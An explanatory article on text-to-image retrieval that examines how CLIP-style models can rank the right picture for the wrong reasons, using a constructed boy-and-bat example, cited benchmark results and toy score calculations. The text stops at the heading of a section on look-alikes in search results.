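# Right Results for Wrong Reasons in Image Retrieval: Telling Grounded Matches from Lucky Ones

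## What it means for an image search to be right for the wrong reason

Text-to-image retrieval ranks a collection of pictures by how well they fit a written query. Most current systems turn the query and every picture into lists of numbers and compare the lists. This gives each picture a single score, which doesn't indicate which part of the picture produced it. A suitable picture can therefore reach the top of the results because of its background, lettering in a corner, or the model confusing one object with another. The user gets a good result, but the same system may fail on another picture that lacks the lettering or contains only the object the model mistook for the right one.

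Machine-learning researchers call this kind of success the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got the right answers by responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression, not by doing arithmetic.

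### From captions to a ranking

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a picture or a text so that a program can compare the two. Image search usually uses a dual encoder, a model with one network for pictures and another for texts, which both produce embeddings of the same length. *LARE* (2026), a paper on text-to-image retrieval, calls this the dominant approach. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet.

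Training works on batches. Suppose a batch holds *N* pictures, each with its own caption. The program embeds all of them and computes a similarity for every picture with every caption, which makes *N*² numbers. Only *N* of these belong to real pairs, and the other *N*² − *N* belong to wrong combinations. With four pairs there are sixteen similarities, four to raise and twelve to lower. Training adjusts both networks accordingly. If $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of picture *i* to caption *k*, the quantity to make small for picture *i* is

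$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the right caption's share among all *N* captions. The temperature τ, a small positive number, controls how sharply that share changes with differences in similarity. A second, symmetric term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a picture's representation should lie close to that of its own caption and far from those of other pictures' captions. This aim does not specify which features of the picture should produce the match. If one picture in the batch shows a park and the rest show kitchens, the park alone may be enough to pick out the right caption, whatever else the caption mentions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives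 a similar explanation for CLIP's strong response to lettering and faces. These features often identify a picture, so they help match it to its caption.

After training, searching takes little computation. The operator embeds the gallery (the collection people will search) and stores the results. For each query, the system computes one more embedding and sorts the gallery by similarity to it. *MASCOT* (2026) contrasts this with fusion models, which take in a picture and a text together and predict how well they match. A fusion model has to run again for every new pair.

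Storing embeddings makes ranking much faster. In *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, Dutta and Kanungo (2026) had several systems rank 25 candidate pictures for each of 1,000 queries. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 took 0.66 seconds for the whole set. The language model GPT-4.1, which received all 25 pictures with each query, took 6,100 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 9,415. The 0.66 seconds exclude the time to create the embeddings, roughly 2 seconds per query and 2.5 per picture, but each picture needs to be embedded only once. The three systems did not differ significantly in accuracy on this test.

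In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a single network that they built from Google's Gemini model to handle text, pictures, sound and video. The model is not strictly a dual encoder, but for image search it still embeds pictures and texts separately and ranks by the same measure as CLIP, so the questions about dual encoders apply to it as well.

That measure, the similarity score, is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a picture *x* with embedding $\mathbf{z}_x$ and a text *t* with embedding $\mathbf{z}_t$, Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *ViCLIP-OT*, give the standard formula:

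$$\mathrm{sim}(x,t) = \frac{\mathbf{z}_x \cdot \mathbf{z}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_x \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{z}_t \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result, which always lies between −1 and 1. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are much longer (3,072 entries in Gemini Embedding 2), but the arithmetic is the same.

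A raw cosine score means little by itself because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space, and even an unrelated picture and text get a positive score. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) therefore compares the scores of matching pairs with a baseline from mismatched pairs. The baseline hardly matters in a search, since the system uses the scores only to rank pictures.

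A typical dual encoder compresses the whole picture into a single vector, as *LARE* notes, and it does so before anyone types a query. This makes search fast, but the system then compares only vectors and never returns to the pixels to check for a particular object. Wrong associations are older than this design, as Karpathy, Joulin and Li (2014) found in *Deep Fragment Embeddings for Bidirectional Image Sentence Mapping*. Their model displayed which phrase it had paired with which region, information that a single cosine score doesn't provide, so they could see that it had chosen a sentence about a blue person because of a blue flag.

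### Counting hits

Evaluators usually judge a search system by Recall@K, the share of queries whose labelled picture appears among the first *K* results. For a set of queries *Q*, with $r_q$ for the position of the labelled picture in the ranking for query *q*, it is

$$\mathrm{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[\,r_q \le K\,]$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the condition holds and zero if it does not. The name can mislead readers who know the word from other kinds of search, where recall means the share of all relevant items that a system finds. Here one hit per query is enough. The highway study had four correct pictures for each of its 75 descriptions, in a gallery of 300, and it too counted a query as a success if at least one of the four came up in the first *K*.

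Shanbhogue and colleagues report that Gemini Embedding 2 has a Recall@1 of 62.9 percent on MSCOCO and 89.1 percent on Flickr30k, two standard collections of photographs with human-written captions. This means that for about 37 of every 100 MSCOCO captions, the top-ranked picture was not the one the caption was written for.

Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, examined one CLIP model's misses on MSCOCO and found that in 41 percent of them the model had picked a "hub", a picture that comes up for many captions it does not match. A hub's high scores evidently owe little to any particular query. But when someone eventually enters a query that a hub does fit, its first place counts as a hit, just as it would for a picture that ranked first because of what the query asked for.

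### Four pictures and three questions

A constructed example makes the difference easier to pin down. Nobody took these photographs and no model has scored them. The query is "a boy swinging a bat in a park", and the gallery holds four pictures:

- In picture A the bat is plain to see, but the boy is half hidden and little of the park shows.
- In picture B a boy swings a small, blurred bat, while skis lean on a bench in front.
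- In picture C a boy holds up a ski, and there is no bat.
- In picture D a boy stands in a park with empty hands.

The query has four query units, or parts that a person can check one at a time: the boy, the bat, the swinging and the park. Pictures A and B contain all four, even if some are hard to make out, and are the only relevant pictures.

Suppose the system ranks B first. Whether B counts as correct depends on how the benchmark was built. If the query began as a caption for A, then A is the labelled picture and B counts as a miss at *K* = 1, although it fits the words just as well. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge that captions in Flickr30k can fit more than one picture.

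Does B satisfy the query? Anyone who looks at it closely can answer that, without a benchmark and without the model. B does.

Neither the label nor a close look at the picture can settle whether B's score depended on the content that satisfies the query, because neither shows how the model computed the score. B may have ranked first because of the boy with the bat. The model may instead have mistaken the skis for a bat, which would have produced the same ranking even if the boy had no bat.

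Relevance and basis are separate, so they form a two-by-two table. Its entries describe what *could* explain a high rank for three of the pictures.

| | The score rests on requested content that is really there | The score rests on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant picture | Grounded match: B ranks high because a boy is swinging a bat in a park | Lucky match: B ranks high because the model treats the skis as a bat |
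| Irrelevant picture | Incomplete match: D ranks high because of the boy and the park | Error on a false basis: C ranks high because the model treats the ski as a bat |

A relevant picture is a grounded match if its high score depends on the content that makes it relevant, and a lucky match if the score depends on something else. "Depends" here means that changing the content would change the score. Suppose a picture is relevant because it shows a bat. If the bat were removed and everything else stayed the same, a grounded match would lose much of its score, while a lucky match would keep it.

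Here, "the content that makes it relevant" has to include the bat and the swing, because B and D both have a boy and a park. A model that gives B a high score for the boy and the park is responding to things the query mentions, but if its score doesn't also respond to the bat and the swing, it has no grounds for preferring B to D. If it ranks B higher anyway, perhaps because B's colours are brighter, the match is lucky.

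In practice, many scores will fall somewhere between the table's two columns. B's score might come partly from the bat and partly from the skis, and it then makes sense to ask how much each contributed and whether B would keep its rank without the skis. The table divides a continuous scale into two categories, which is still useful because the usual measures do not record where a score falls on that scale.

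Whether a match is lucky depends on the model as well as the picture. Kauffmann and colleagues compared several models on the same two photographs of garbage trucks, in a test of image-to-image similarity with no written query. All the models correctly represented the photographs as similar. CLIP relied on a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn from pictures without captions, relied on the truck itself. A photograph of a garbage truck without the logo could therefore drop in CLIP's ranking but keep its place in the other two.

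They also measured how much accuracy depended on the logo, though in classification and not in search. A simple classifier that used CLIP's embeddings to tell eight kinds of truck apart reached 85.0 percent accuracy on the original pictures. When they inserted the logo into every picture, so that it no longer indicated one kind of truck, accuracy fell to 80.5 percent. The classifier kept most of its accuracy, so CLIP had plainly encoded a good deal about trucks. The other 4.5 points had depended on the logo, which no one could have known from the original score alone.

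The two-by-two table has a precedent in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) ran each question three times: with all the objects in the picture, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. They counted an answer as well grounded if it stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones. They split the well-grounded and badly grounded answers into correct and incorrect ones.

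A model's answer can be wrong but well grounded. For example, the model may use exactly the right part of the picture but answer "man" where the annotation is "boy". Retrieval is less clear-cut than question answering, where an answer either changes or stays the same. A similarity score changes by degrees, and a picture's rank depends on what else is in the gallery.

Correct answers for the wrong reasons have been common, at least in visual question answering. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) tested two methods, HINT and SCR, that use human guidance to steer a model towards the relevant regions of an image. Only 29.76 percent of correct answers were properly grounded with HINT, and 19.78 percent with SCR. These models are old and the task is different, so the percentages can't be used to estimate grounding in image search today. But the paper's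 warning that a few hand-picked pictures prove very little either way still applies, because a researcher can find correct answers from the same model that rest on the relevant region and others that don't.

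## How partial overlap between picture and query adds up to a high score

A picture that lacks something the query asks for can outrank a picture that has everything, because a single score lets good agreement on one query unit make up for poor agreement on another. For the query "a boy swinging a bat in a park", the clear bat in picture A can make up for how little it shows of the boy or the park, and the boy and the park in picture D can make up for the missing bat.

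Suppose a model gave each picture a match value between 0 and 1 for the boy, the bat and the park, then averaged the three to get the picture's score. The values below are invented, and the swinging is left out for now.

| Picture | Boy | Bat | Park | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.633 |

D wins even though it has no bat. It scores 0.7 lower than A on the bat, but 0.4 higher on the boy and 0.4 higher on the park. If its bat value were zero, D would still tie with A.

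The ranking depends on how the three values are combined. If the score were the lowest of the three, A would get 0.5 and D only 0.1. A weighted mean can also reverse the order, and when the scores are close, a small change in the weights is enough. If the boy and the park split the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than D once the bat has more than 4/11 of the total, or about 36 percent instead of the 33 percent it has under equal weighting.

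Real encoders do not compute an explicit mean, because they have no separate values for boy, bat and park. The mean is still a useful first approximation because of how dot products work. If the query's embedding were simply the sum of one vector per unit, its dot product with the picture's embedding would be

$$\mathbf{z}_x \cdot \mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{z}_x \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\text{boy}} + \mathbf{z}_x \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\text{bat}} + \mathbf{z}_x \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\text{park}}$$

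Large first and third terms would then make up for a small second one. Using the cosine doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the vectors' lengths scales all three terms equally.

The simplification leaves out how words affect each other. A text encoder processes them together, so "bat" may contribute something different beside "boy swinging" than beside "cave". The units may also differ in weight, and swinging is a relation between the boy and the bat, which a list of separate items can't express. Finally, the toy values assume that only a bat can raise the bat's value, but a ski that the model misidentifies as a bat would raise it too.

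Real systems make errors of this kind in tests. *Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation* (2026) covers searches that combine a picture with a written change to it. In one example, the top result has the jug, the sponge and roughly the garage-like background that the query asked for, but the jug's handle is not the required black.

Wu, Ju and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIAD* that similarity in other respects can't make up for breaking a requirement. Someone who asks for a scarf like this one, "but blue and not patterned", has no use for a very similar patterned scarf. In one part of their benchmark, each query combines a product picture with text stating one to three conditions, and the system ranks 1,000 candidates. The measure is mean average precision, which reaches 1 only if every correct candidate ranks above every wrong one. CLIP scored 0.185 on fashion and 0.065 on cars. Its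 low scores may come partly from having to merge a picture and text into one query, which ordinary text search doesn't require. But even the strongest embedding model, WeMM-Embedding-9B, reached only 0.547 on fashion and 0.367 on cars.

### When a false detail raises the score

D's strong matches for the boy and the park would matter less if the missing bat lowered its score a lot. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether a false detail lowers the score at all. They took a short, correct description of a picture and added one plausible but wrong detail. For example, if a picture shows a dog but no skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog". They call the longer text a half-truth.

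For a picture *x*, a short description *t* and its half-truth $t^-$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{HT}} = \Pr[\,s(x,t) > s(x,t^-)\,]$$

where *s* is the similarity score. This is the share of comparisons in which the short, correct text scores higher. Guessing would give 50 percent.

To build the comparisons, a language model first split human-written captions into entities, such as "brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn". It then wrote foils, which are copies of these with one detail changed, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". The short description was one entity from the caption, and the half-truth added one foil to it, for example turning "log" into "log and zebras".

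A foil can be true by accident, since captions don't mention everything in a picture. Kargi and colleagues therefore had two other models screen the foils, then checked the final candidates against the pictures and discarded any that were correct or ambiguous. This left 1,437 comparisons, 757 with an added entity and 680 with an added relation. They come from three sets: MSCOCO pictures with foils by the language model Qwen, MSCOCO pictures with foils by another model, Mistral, and web pictures from CC3M with foils by Qwen.

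On the 509 comparisons in the first set, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | All | Added entity | Added relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 |

CLIP did worse than guessing. In about two thirds of cases, the false detail did not lower its score. Its accuracy was similarly low on the other two sets, at 28.6 and 36.1 percent, so the result does not depend on one foil writer or one source of pictures. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captions with their words shuffled to make wrong answers, did better overall but stayed below 50 percent on relations.

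CS-CLIP is Kargi and colleagues' own model. They trained CLIP further on COCO, using parts of captions as well as whole ones. For each picture $x_i$, the program samples a correct unit $u_i$ and its foil $\tilde{u}_i$, and the quantity to make small is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s(x_i,u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(x_i,u_j)/\tau) + \exp(s(x_i,\tilde{u}_i)/\tau)}$$

This is CLIP's training loss applied to units, with one extra term for the foil, and it leaves search unchanged. To minimize this loss, the model has to score "brown horse" above "white horse" for the same picture, and above units from other pictures in the batch.

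The foils account for much of the gain. With shuffled captions and training on units but no matched foils, accuracy was 47.7 percent. Adding the foils raised it to 76.4 percent, and raised accuracy on relations from 30.6 to 79.2 percent. Splitting captions into units mattered less. When the researchers put entity and relation foils into whole captions instead, the model reached 82.7 percent on relations and 66.5 percent on entities. With only entity foils in whole captions, it reached just 36.5 percent on relations. It makes sense that foils help, because the other captions in a CLIP training batch seldom differ from the right one in only one detail.

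A model could do well on this test by giving every longer text a lower score. Kargi and colleagues therefore also counted how often a true addition raised the score *and* a false one lowered it. CS-CLIP did both in 58.2 percent of the same comparisons, and CLIP in 18.9 percent. CS-CLIP's figure is 18.2 points below its half-truth accuracy, so in a fair number of cases it lowered the score for the false detail without raising it for the true one.

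CS-CLIP also lost some general ability. Its average accuracy at classifying pictures without task-specific training was 59.9 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for CLIP, although ordinary further training on COCO alone lowered CLIP's accuracy to 62.0 percent. A standard search score may reveal little about half-truth accuracy. Half-truth accuracy was 43.8 percent after ordinary training and 76.4 percent for CS-CLIP, but the two models' average Recall@1 on COCO and Flickr8k differed by no more than 0.1 points in either direction.

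### Choosing a text is not choosing a picture

Let *q* be the full query and *q′* the shorter "a boy in a park". The half-truth test checks whether picture D scores higher with the shorter text, $s(D,q') > s(D,q)$. Image search compares pictures on the same text, so a search for *q* depends on whether picture A scores higher than D, $s(A,q) > s(D,q)$.

A model can fail the first test and still pass the second. Suppose adding the bat to the query raises D's score from 0.25 to 0.26 and A's from 0.22 to 0.28. The false detail has raised D's score, but A now ranks first because its score has risen more. CLIP's 34.0 percent shows that a missing object doesn't reliably lower a picture's score, but because rankings also depend on the other pictures' scores, it doesn't estimate how often a search ranks a picture like D first. Kargi and colleagues leave for future work the reverse test, which adds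 wrong elements to the picture.

They do report results on seven existing benchmarks that supply wrong pictures as well as wrong texts. Given a text, CLIP scored the right picture highest in 38.6 percent of cases on average, and CS-CLIP in 39.8. That gain is very small compared with the jump in half-truth accuracy. These benchmarks also cover other abilities, such as counting and spatial relations, so they do not directly measure how A scores against D. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model which handles half-truths well will choose pictures much better.

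*Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities* (2025) gives an example in which two pictures are scored against one caption, as in a search. The caption is "a man is swinging a racket", and the wrong picture differs from the right one in the action it shows. ComCLIP, a method built on CLIP, scored the wrong picture higher, at 0.2182 against 0.2153 for the right one. The paper's own method ranked them correctly, scoring the right picture 0.2260 and the wrong one 0.2101. One pair can't show how common the error is, but it shows that a small difference in score can decide a ranking when most of the content matches.

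### The right things in the wrong arrangement

Swinging a racket is a relation, and CLIP also did worst on relations in the half-truth test, possibly because its score depends on which things the text mentions but hardly on how they are related. Researchers compare this to a bag of words, which keeps a text's words but not their order. A model that worked this way would probably give similar scores to a boy swinging a bat and a boy watching someone else swing one.

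In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) asked where information about which property belongs to which object gets lost. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects and gave CLIP two captions for each, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the correct caption about half the time, no better than guessing.

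They then examined the picture and text embeddings separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute, such as the colour of the cube, from a finished embedding. The test scenes used pairings of object and attribute that were not in the probe's training data. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of scenes.

| Scenes | CLIP choosing a caption | Probe on picture embeddings | Probe on text embeddings | Choosing a caption after a linear map |
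|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

CLIP acts like a bag of words only when it compares a picture with a text. The picture and text embeddings each hold information about which colour belongs to which object, but the similarity score doesn't use it. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those embeddings reached 0.66 for pictures and 0.85 for texts. The text score is high for encoders that should lack this information, so the evidence that CLIP's embeddings hold it is stronger for pictures than for texts.

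The last column of the table shows the results of a simple fix. The researchers multiplied every text embedding by one matrix before comparing it with the pictures. They trained only that matrix, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The picture embeddings are unchanged, so an image search operator would not have to embed the gallery again.

It is less clear how well this repair works outside such simple scenes. As the number of objects grew, the probes' accuracy on picture embeddings fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. In Kargi and colleagues' comparison, the repaired model raised accuracy from 48.5 to 78.9 percent on ARO, a benchmark of attributes, relations and word order. It did worse than plain CLIP on two other benchmarks that test which attribute belongs to which object, scoring 57.7 percent against CLIP's 60.7 on ColorSwap and 32.9 against 41.9 on COLA.

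Handling relations correctly may require training the image encoder as well as the text encoder. When Kargi and colleagues trained only CS-CLIP's text encoder, the model scored 50.6 percent on relations in the half-truth test, compared with 79.2 percent when they trained both encoders.

### Large objects, central objects and first words

The toy calculation gave the boy, the bat and the park equal weight, but the parts of a scene evidently don't have equal weight in CLIP's embeddings. *CLIP Under the Microscope*, a 2025 study, measured this with computer-generated pictures of 72 everyday objects, including skis and baseball bats. Each picture showed two to five objects, one of them larger than the rest, and the large object's position varied.

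To test CLIP's image encoder, the researchers took each picture of several objects and searched for the most similar picture of a single object. When the first picture had one large object and two small ones, OpenAI's CLIP model ViT-L/14 matched it to a picture of the large object in 74.2 percent of cases and to each of the small ones in about 13 percent. Classifiers trained on the same embeddings identified the large object almost every time and each small one about a third of the time. A third is far above chance with 72 kinds of object to choose from, so the embeddings do contain information about the small objects, but less than about the large one.

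The text encoder favours the object named first. For texts that list three objects, such as "pizza and apple and desk", the most similar single-object text named the first object in 57.7 percent of cases, the second in 26.8 and the third in 15.6. However, classifiers recovered the third object from the embedding in 83.5 percent of cases and the second in only 49.7, so information about an object does not decline steadily with its position in the text.

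*Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests where the two biases come from. The image encoder divides a picture into patches, and it may favor large objects because they cover more of them. Captions tend to name large objects first, so training the model to match pictures with captions could lead the text encoder to favor early words. The preference for the first object grew steadily as a CLIP model was trained, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

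The same text shows the two biases working together. Each picture had a correct caption that listed all its objects and a wrong one that replaced one of them with a different object. When both captions began with the large object, OpenAI's CLIP scored the correct one higher in 80.5 percent of cases. When the researchers moved the large object to the end of the correct caption and left the wrong one unchanged, the figure fell to 60.7 percent. NegCLIP's fell from 76.7 to 46.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Mentioning the large object early could therefore outweigh naming an object that wasn't in the picture.

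Our query names the boy first, and a boy is usually larger than his bat. Both biases would therefore help D, although the experiments used lists of objects, not sentences describing an action. The importance of word order also varies. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that swapping the first two sentences of long descriptions changed OpenAI CLIP's text-to-image result on the Urban1k dataset by only 0.1 points, possibly because CLIP performed worse in general. SigLIP, a related family of models, was more sensitive to added filler sentences and lost its lead over CLIP as the filler grew longer.

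An object's position matters as well as its size. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 CLIP-family models in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, using photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. Each model had to choose among four descriptions, and the right one named both things. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was correct for 94.2 percent of the photographs with the object on the furniture, near the centre, and for 76.7 percent of the others. Accuracy dropped for all 17 models. An object under a chair might be harder to see, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial pictures in which the object stayed the same size and only its position changed. Accuracy was again lower away from the centre.

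They traced the loss to the last step of the image encoder, which combines the information from all the patches into one vector. In the models they examined, the patches still contained information about off-centre objects before this step. In one pair of photographs, "dog" was among the strongest concepts in the embedding when the dog was central, but not when it was near the edge.

In *RegRet*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how this compression can affect a search. For the query "a red van with white strips", the retrieval model LamRA returned wrong pictures that shared "a dominant visual pattern" of red vehicles with white stripes filling most of the frame. The correct picture showed the van as one part of a wider scene, and its embedding was closer to "two cars in front of a building". Liang and colleagues attribute this to the single embedding, which has to represent the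 whole picture and so loses local detail. They infer this from a few examples, but their explanation fits the experiments on object size.

Their own system, RegRet, encodes a marked region of the picture separately and uses the rest of the scene only as context. On their benchmark of region-level searches, it averaged 78.8 percent before any training on matched pairs of regions, while LamRA averaged 63.1 percent with the best of three simpler ways of indicating the region. RegRet's training also included detailed descriptions of regions, so the separate encoding may not explain the whole difference. RegRet also requires the relevant region to be marked, so in a large gallery an object detector would have to propose regions before anyone types a query.

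## How a misread object moves an image up the ranking

A model that mistakes a ski for a bat scores the picture as if it showed a bat. The 2014 model of Karpathy and colleagues compares parts of the picture with parts of the sentence, one pair at a time, which makes it possible to see exactly how much a misread object adds to the score.

An object detector first proposes boxes, areas of the picture that probably contain an object. The model keeps the top 19 and adds the whole picture as a twentieth fragment. A parser splits the sentence into pairs of grammatically related words, such as "black dog". The model embeds all these fragments in one space and takes the inner product of every picture fragment with every sentence fragment. (The inner product is the numerator of the cosine, without the division by length.) The score of picture *x* for sentence *t* is

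$$S(x,t) = \frac{1}{P\,(M+n)} \sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[\,\mathbf{v}_p \cdot \mathbf{s}_m\,\right]_+$$

*P* is the number of picture fragments, with embeddings $\mathbf{v}_p$, and *M* is the number of sentence fragments, with embeddings $\mathbf{s}_m$. The brackets with a plus sign keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. The constant *n*, which Karpathy and colleagues set to 10, keeps short sentences from having an advantage.

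In an image search, every picture is compared with the same query and has 20 fragments, so the fraction in front doesn't affect the ranking. For a query with five fragments, it is 1/(20 × 15), or 1/300. If the box around a pair of skis has an inner product of 3 with the fragment "swinging bat", it adds 0.01 to the picture's score, as much as a real bat with the same inner product would.

Because negative inner products count as zero, a box can raise a score but never lower it. A picture without a bat gets zero for the bat rather than a penalty. The sum also runs over all the boxes, so if the detector draws two boxes around the same skis, the misreading counts twice. Karpathy and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which the detector sometimes finds several people inside one person and the model, which has no information about position, can't distinguish them from a real group.

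In their example of the blue flag, a line on the picture connects the words about a blue person to a flag in the bottom right corner. The model was retrieving a sentence for a picture, but the same score ranks pictures for a sentence, so the flag could also raise the picture's rank in a search for someone dressed in blue. If such a person stood elsewhere in the picture, the result would look correct.

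Training can reinforce errors like this because captions do not indicate which box a phrase refers to. The training procedure treats a box as a match for a phrase in the picture's caption if their inner product is positive. If no box qualifies, the procedure picks the one with the highest inner product. Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have missed the right object. If it missed a small bat, and the skis had the highest inner product with the word "bat", training would push the skis and the word closer together.

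Some recent models also embed objects separately. *ObjEmbed* (2026) shows three searches in which its model ranked the right picture first and drew a box around the object it had matched. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which embeds the whole picture, didn't retrieve the right picture in any of the three. Three chosen examples are weak evidence of accuracy, but the box lets a user check whether the model found a bat or a ski.

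### Skis that count as a bat

The toy calculation for pictures A and D can be extended to B and C, again with invented values. Suppose that a picture's value for the bat is the score of its best-matching region. This is simpler than the fragment model's sum over all regions but has a similar effect. In picture B, the small, blurred bat scores only 0.2, but the skis score 0.7 if the model treats them as a bat, so the picture's value is 0.7. In picture C, the ski that the boy is holding up also scores 0.7.

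| Picture | Boy | Park | Bat, skis misread | Mean | Bat, skis read correctly | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.8 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.2 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.733 | 0.1 | 0.533 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.1 | 0.633 |

With the misreading, B ranks first, but it is a lucky match because its real bat adds nothing to the score. C, which has no bat, scores only 0.017 lower, and B's lead comes from the park.

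Suppose a developer fixes the model so that it no longer mistakes skis for bats. C drops to last place, as it should. But B falls to third, and D, the boy with empty hands, moves up to first, so the top result is worse even though the model is more accurate about skis.

This happens because the model scored the skis too high as a bat and also scored the small real bat too low. B needs a bat value above 0.35 to beat D. The skis supplied that value, but the bat alone does not, so correcting the first fault exposes the second. A developer who looked only at the top result might undo a good repair, when it would be better to keep it and also improve the model on small objects.

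The effect on a benchmark depends on its labels. If both A and B count as correct, the repair turns a hit at *K* = 1 into a miss, although the model correctly orders two of the four pairs of relevant and irrelevant images both before and after the repair. If only B counts, it falls from first to third, and the query becomes a miss at *K* = 2 as well. If only A counts because the query was originally its caption, the repair moves A from fourth to second, so Recall@1 stays the same and Recall@2 improves.

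Such a repair could therefore lower the hit rate, but the example doesn't show that this is likely. Misreading skis helps only when a suitable picture happens to contain skis too. In a gallery full of winter sports, the misreading would push many pictures like C above A, so the repair would probably raise the hit rate.

### When the wrong word enters the index

Some systems search text descriptions of images instead of image embeddings. A classifier or captioning model produces these descriptions in advance, and the system matches the query against them. If the model misreads an object, the wrong word enters the index.

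Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and Padró (2023), in *Visual Semantic Relatedness Dataset for Image Captioning*, used two classifiers and an object detector to label the pictures in COCO. They kept up to three labels from each and dropped those with a probability below 0.2. Some labels were still badly wrong. For a photograph of women on a marble-looking bench, one of them eating a wedge of watermelon, the labels were "fountain", "sax" and "oboe". For a woman with her arms raised under a kite, they included "parachute", a more understandable mistake.

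Sabir and colleagues also tried the labels in a search. They used one picture's labels as the query, and the system returned the picture whose caption fitted them best. In one example, the label was "guitar" when it should have been "knife". In another, the label "fountain" was false, but the search still found the correct picture through its caption. They do not report what the search would have returned without the false label, so it may have helped produce the right result or simply done no harm.

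A word in an index is cruder than a similarity score. A classifier may rate "bat" only slightly above "ski", but once "bat" is in the index, the picture matches a search for bats as strongly as any other picture with that label. However, people can read an index and correct it. Someone comparing the labels with the pictures would find the false "bat" for picture C. They would find nothing wrong with picture B, because it does contain a bat, even if the classifier produced the label by misreading the skis.

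Captions have a further source of error. In Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, the term "object hallucination" refers to a caption that mentions an object the picture doesn't contain. Their measure for whole captions, which they call CHAIR, is

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

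It covers 80 kinds of object. Depending on the captioning model, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions for a standard COCO test set mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture. Captioning models have changed completely since 2018, so these rates are only of historical interest, but the study's analysis of the causes still applies.

A captioning model may name an object that isn't there because it misread the picture, or because the word usually follows the ones before it. To tell these causes apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The picture model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". In general, the captioning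 models that hallucinated most made errors like the language model's, and those that hallucinated least made errors like the picture model's.

The two causes put the same wrong word in the index, but they need different remedies. Better vision will remove the word "bat" when the model mistook a ski for a bat, but it may not when the model added the word because it followed "a boy swinging a". One wrong word can also lead to others. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented a model from naming absent objects, the words that followed changed in 47.3 percent of cases.

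The usual measures of caption quality could miss this kind of error. One caption put a woman on a bench that wasn't in the picture and scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human captions. Another model's caption for the same picture didn't mention a bench and scored 0.54.

### Look-alikes in search results

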